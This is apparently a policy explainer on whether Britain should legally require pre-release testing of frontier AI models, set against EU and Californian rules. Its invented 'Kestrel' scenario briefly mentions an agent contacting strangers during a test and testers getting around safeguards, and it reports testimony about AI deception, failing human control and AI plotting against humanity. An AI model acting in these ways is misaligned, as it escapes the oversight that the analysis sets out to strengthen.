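If Parliament gave AISI or a new regulator powers to stop a product, it could require that body to publish an annual list of the models it had tested, report every refusal and appear before a named committee several times a year. MPs could question the body's proposed head before the appointment. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but a committee could hear it in private.

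The law should also deal with staff who move between government and the companies. In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She asked whether he had any conflict of interest too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. A frontier regulator would often face the same question, because many of the people qualified to run it will have worked for the companies.

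### One model under the proposed system

Suppose an American developer with many British customers trains a model called Kestrel. Ministers have set the limits on risk, a new regulator enforces them, and AISI does the testing. The dates and results in this example are invented.

| When | What the developer must do | What happens, and who decides |
|---|---|---|
| January, before training | Notify the regulator and submit a containment plan | The regulator asks for tighter internet controls |
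| March, during training | Report that an early version has passed a warning level for hacking | The regulator requires live monitoring before staff may use it |
| April, internal use | Report within 24 hours that an agent contacted strangers during a test | AISI investigates, and the regulator orders a repair |
| May, six weeks before launch | Give AISI versions with and without safeguards | AISI finds a way around the safeguards in three hours |
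| June, two weeks before launch | Submit a safety case | An approved assessor disputes the company's claims about its monitoring |
| Late June, planned launch | Hold the public release | The regulator allows use by vetted cyber defenders only, and the developer appeals |
| August | Submit improved safeguards for another test | The regulator permits a public release, but not open weights |
| October, after launch | Report that criminals have used Kestrel against a hospital | The regulator restricts the model, and a court decides whether the developer owes compensation |

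Under present law, the developer could have launched Kestrel in June whatever AISI found. It might well still have given AISI the model in May and fixed some of the weaknesses, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their own models. The main difference under a frontier AI law comes in late June, when the company and the testers disagree and someone other than the company decides.

The regulator would have much less control over the earlier steps. If the developer trained Kestrel in California and ignored the containment plan, British officials could not easily inspect its computers. Their main threat would be to keep the finished model off the British market, which might not be enough. The regulator could also get the June decision wrong. If the safeguards were already adequate, the delay would have kept a useful product from British customers for two months.

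### The government's position

The government normally has two months to answer a committee report, so this answer is due by about 18 January 2027. Burnham's four principles of 30 November give some idea of what it might accept. Byrne told him that they echoed much of the report.

They agree most clearly on incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham also said that people must be able to "intervene" when AI goes wrong, which could justify a power to stop a release, but he did not say who would have it. He wants to keep powerful models away from "bad actors", which is hard to reconcile with the unrestricted release of open weights, though he announced no limit on them. The principles do not mention compensation for victims or protection for whistleblowers.

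## Would compulsory testing work for the UK?

Burnham's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He was rejecting the most direct way of enforcing one of the four principles Burnham had set out six days earlier. This was firmer than the government's position in September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that every option was still open.

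The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had asked for the same kind of testing. In a speech in Qatar, she urged developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators examine their most advanced models before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). She was making a request of the companies, so she did not contradict Reynolds. The government wants the tests too, and the dispute is about whether requiring them would give Britain more testing or less.

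### The case for compulsion

Voluntary testing can put a careful company at a disadvantage. If one developer gives AISI six weeks with a new model and a rival gives it none, the rival may reach customers first and faces no penalty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised this problem in September in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), where it asked what prevents competition from producing "a race to the bottom in safety". A duty on every developer to allow testing would remove the advantage of skipping it. AISI would also no longer have to rely on goodwill, which failed it that month.

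Metreweli argued for early testing mainly because mistakes are hard to undo. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. That is literally true only of open-weight models. Developers can withdraw closed models, as Anthropic did with two in June, but this doesn't recover data that a criminal has already stolen with them.

She also compared AISI's £80 million with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026), *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, gives the proportion as 0.004%. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and data centres that a tester doesn't need. But it does raise a practical problem for supporters of a law, because AISI would need more staff or a lot of outside help if every developer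 had to submit every frontier model.

Metreweli likened independent evaluation to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Those checks are compulsory, so her comparison supports compulsory testing, which goes further than what she asked for. A drug company generally can't market a new medicine in Britain until a regulator has accepted the evidence from its trials, and an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified the design.

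Aviation also shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer. American officials delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority closed British airspace to the 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the United States grounded it. So Britain can block an American product on safety grounds, at least when it has the legal power and other countries are doing the same.

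The comparison with medicines is weaker on what a test can prove. A medicine is tested for a particular illness at a particular dose, whereas a frontier model "can serve many purposes", as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in its November report. A law could reasonably require a company to submit its model for testing and respond to the results. But a law that allowed only "safe" models on sale would require someone to determine that a model is safe, which AISI says nobody can yet do.

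### Reynolds's case against a law

Reynolds's main fear is that Britain would pass a law and lose "access to the frontier models" as a result. He argued that rivalry between the United States and China drives much of the race, and that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players but no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

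British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter points out, so a delayed launch could affect many industries at once. Reynolds also argued that Britain needs the best models to deal with the dangers they create. For example, a hospital trying to find flaws in its software before an attacker does would be worse off with an older model.

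But his argument is stronger against some laws than others. On the same programme, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. Britain could not impose that alone, because most training happens abroad. Requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain is much more modest, and they could comply without changing how they train their models. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right about this narrower kind of law.

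Officials also worry that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Companies sometimes offer more than a law would probably require. In October, according to Lin, Anthropic let six researchers from METR, the non-profit evaluator, see roughly as much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR doesn't need the company's permission to publish what it finds, but Anthropic can make it leave out certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

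The risk of compulsory testing is that companies would do no more than the law requires. In financial regulation, the Financial Conduct Authority tries to avoid this by requiring firms to deal with their regulators "in an open and cooperative way" and to tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know. Parliament could impose a similar duty on AI developers, but it might work less well because a bank depends on its British licence, while an American developer has none to lose.

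Opponents of a law also say that rules quickly become outdated, and they have good evidence. AISI's hardest cyber range lasted only five hours against two OpenAI models. Legal definitions become outdated too. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A year later, California set its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher.

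A duty to hand over a model some weeks before launch would last better because it wouldn't specify the tests, but ministers would still have to keep updating the definition of which models it covered.

### What the developers say

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each sent a senior policy executive to give evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who was Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak announced the first promises of early access. The others were Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta.

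The committee had told the companies in advance that it might ask whether testing before release should be "legally mandatory" and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour and evidence that human control was failing.

The MPs first heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, a panel that included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Irving had also been AISI's chief scientist. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks. The researcher also described an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, so MPs can't judge from it how large the risk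 is, but it suggests that some of the people building these systems take the possibility seriously.

In a statement from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee after the session, Byrne said that companies could not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Five weeks later his committee asked for a statutory power over access to models. The companies had evidently not persuaded it that voluntary cooperation was enough.

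AI developers' positions on laws elsewhere are a better guide to what they might accept in Britain than their general support for safety. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter bill that mostly required developers to publish information and later became law.

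OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. On this record, a British duty to publish information would meet much less resistance than a power to block a release. OpenAI might also be more willing to accept a test that it didn't have to repeat in every country.

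Anthropic told prospective investors in October that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Lin reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Given these statements, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that outside testing is excessive, but it could still argue that the US government is better placed than the UK government to require it.

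### What happened in the EU and California

The EU and California have both regulated frontier developers, in different ways:

| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Duties on new models from August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 | Duties from January 2026 |
| Main duties on the largest developers | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents |
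| Must a government tester receive the model before release? | No | No |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, held by the European Commission | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Most of the big developers chose to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the Act's requirements, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code.

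Some products were kept out of the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which work with images as well as text, excludes people and companies based there. But Meta had begun withholding such models in 2024, before these duties applied, and its complaints then were largely about data protection.

In the research that Smith cited against the government's cyber amendment, the share of delayed or withheld models was only four percentage points higher in the EU than in the UK, and the EU's data and competition rules probably explain part of the difference. Britain had no frontier AI law, yet it still missed out on 7% of releases, at least for a time. Reynolds is right that regulation can reduce a country's access, but these figures suggest delays and missing products more than a general withdrawal.

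California is weaker evidence because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there and were unlikely to leave over a duty to publish documents. SB 53 also did not change when a government could see a model.

The EU has done no better than Britain at getting access to models before release, since its cyber security agency had to wait months for Mythos 5. This helps the government's case, though the AI Act never promised that agency early access. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. Developers have shown that they will accept duties to evaluate their own models and report incidents, but no country outside the United States has tested whether they would accept a legal duty to give a government an unreleased model.

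### What could Britain withhold?

**Losing access to the British market** is the strongest threat, because Britain matters commercially to developers such as OpenAI. If a developer earned £1 billion a year from British customers, waiting six weeks for a test would cost it at most about £115 million in sales, and probably far less, because customers would keep paying for the previous model. Leaving would cost it the whole £1 billion every year. The £1 billion is invented, but the comparison holds for any figure, so a threat to leave over a six-week test is hard to believe. It becomes more believable if the test could end in a ban, or if the company fears that twenty other countries will each demand their own test.

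Italy tried something close to this in 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. It made these changes even though Italy is a smaller market than Britain for many technology companies.

Britain's own experience with Apple was less encouraging. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025, after the Home Office reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Apple was defending a central promise to its customers, whereas several AI developers already let AISI test their models. But the case shows that an American company can withdraw a feature from British users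 without leaving the market, and that the US government may support it.

The US government is the harder part of the problem. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Even if a developer were willing to accept a six-week test, its government might object. In Qatar, Metreweli warned about nations "throwing up walls around sovereign capability" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). The June export ban was such a wall, and it came when Britain had no frontier AI law, so avoiding a dispute with the US doesn't guarantee access either.

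**Public contracts** give ministers a smaller but quicker form of pressure. The government could refuse to buy any new frontier model that AISI had not tested before release, probably without a new Act. Google DeepMind's memorandum promises the company neutral treatment in procurement, so ministers would have to apply the condition to every bidder. The condition would not affect a developer that sells only to consumers.

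Data centres give the government less leverage over developers than their cost suggests. Ministers could reserve help with planning and electricity connections for developers that cooperate with AISI. But companies can build elsewhere, and because Britain wants the investment, threatening to refuse it would hurt Britain first.

Google DeepMind is based in London, so British officials can easily reach its staff and records. Using this as leverage would be unfair, though, because the burden would fall mainly on the company that chose to stay in London and has given AISI the clearest promise of access. Google could also move sensitive work to California.

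A British law could cover models offered from abroad by applying to anyone who supplies them to UK customers. The EU does this, and requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there, with an exception for some open models. If a company refused to pay a fine, Parliament could let courts block its service, as the Online Safety Act does for other companies. Some people would get round a block with software that hides their location, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to buy its AI that way.

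A model that anyone can download is much harder to control than a closed one. The law could bind British companies that host it or build products on it, but a Chinese developer with no British business would have little reason to pay a fine. Compulsory testing would therefore work mainly for closed models, which is still useful while they remain more capable than open ones.

### Positions in between

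Parliament could pass a law that supports what AISI already does. The mildest version would require each developer to state, at launch, whether AISI had tested the model, for how long and with what access. California already requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A British rule would have forced Google to say within days whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a question it left open for months. The rule would give no company a serious reason to leave, but a company could still comply by stating that AISI had not tested its model.

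A stronger version would add a power to require access, which ministers could use only if a developer stopped cooperating. AISI could keep its informal meetings with companies that kept cooperating. Ministers took a similar reserve power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act. But they would probably need the access power during a dispute with Washington, when they would be most reluctant to use it.

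Burnham would prefer to start with international standards. In September, the Cabinet Office said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone", in a statement carried by AJ Bell. The same is true of air safety, where countries have their own laws as well as common standards. Metreweli thinks international agreement could include China on incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and crisis hotlines.

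Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals from trusted regulators abroad, which saves companies from repeating all the work. Under an AI law, Britain could accept CAISI's tests in the same way, which would answer OpenAI's complaint about duplication. But CAISI tests models without licensing them, so Britain would still have to decide what to do about the results.

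Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access and do more to build up private assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers and regulators. They want it to turn Inspect into an industry standard and help define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which vets testing and certification bodies, could then certify firms that qualify. The assurance industry already supports about 12,500 British jobs, and the government has estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

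This would add testers, which Metreweli's spending figures suggest Britain needs, and it would leave AISI with useful work if it lost access to American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that widening AISI's remit would take a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The proposal would not solve the access problem, because a private firm also needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer is usually its customer.

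### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Reynolds and Byrne disagree partly about facts. One factual question is whether developers would keep launching in Britain if it required six weeks of testing. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago, and its first serious case will give an early indication of how they react. Another question is whether companies would become more guarded with testers who have legal powers, which AISI could check by comparing what they share before and after a change in the law. A third is how much harm the tests prevent, which is hard to measure because disasters are rare.

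Other disagreements would remain even if both men knew all the facts. Suppose they accepted that compulsory testing would delay every new model by a month, carry a small chance of losing one developer, and prevent one serious cyberattack in ten years. Reynolds could still think this too great a burden on British businesses, while Byrne could think it worth accepting. They might also disagree about who should make that choice. An MP who believes that a private company should never have the final say over a public danger will want a law even if voluntary testing has worked perfectly so far. A minister who cares mainly about results will want evidence that voluntary testing has failed before he supports a law. Whether he thinks it failed in September depends on how much risk he was prepared to accept while AISI was waiting.
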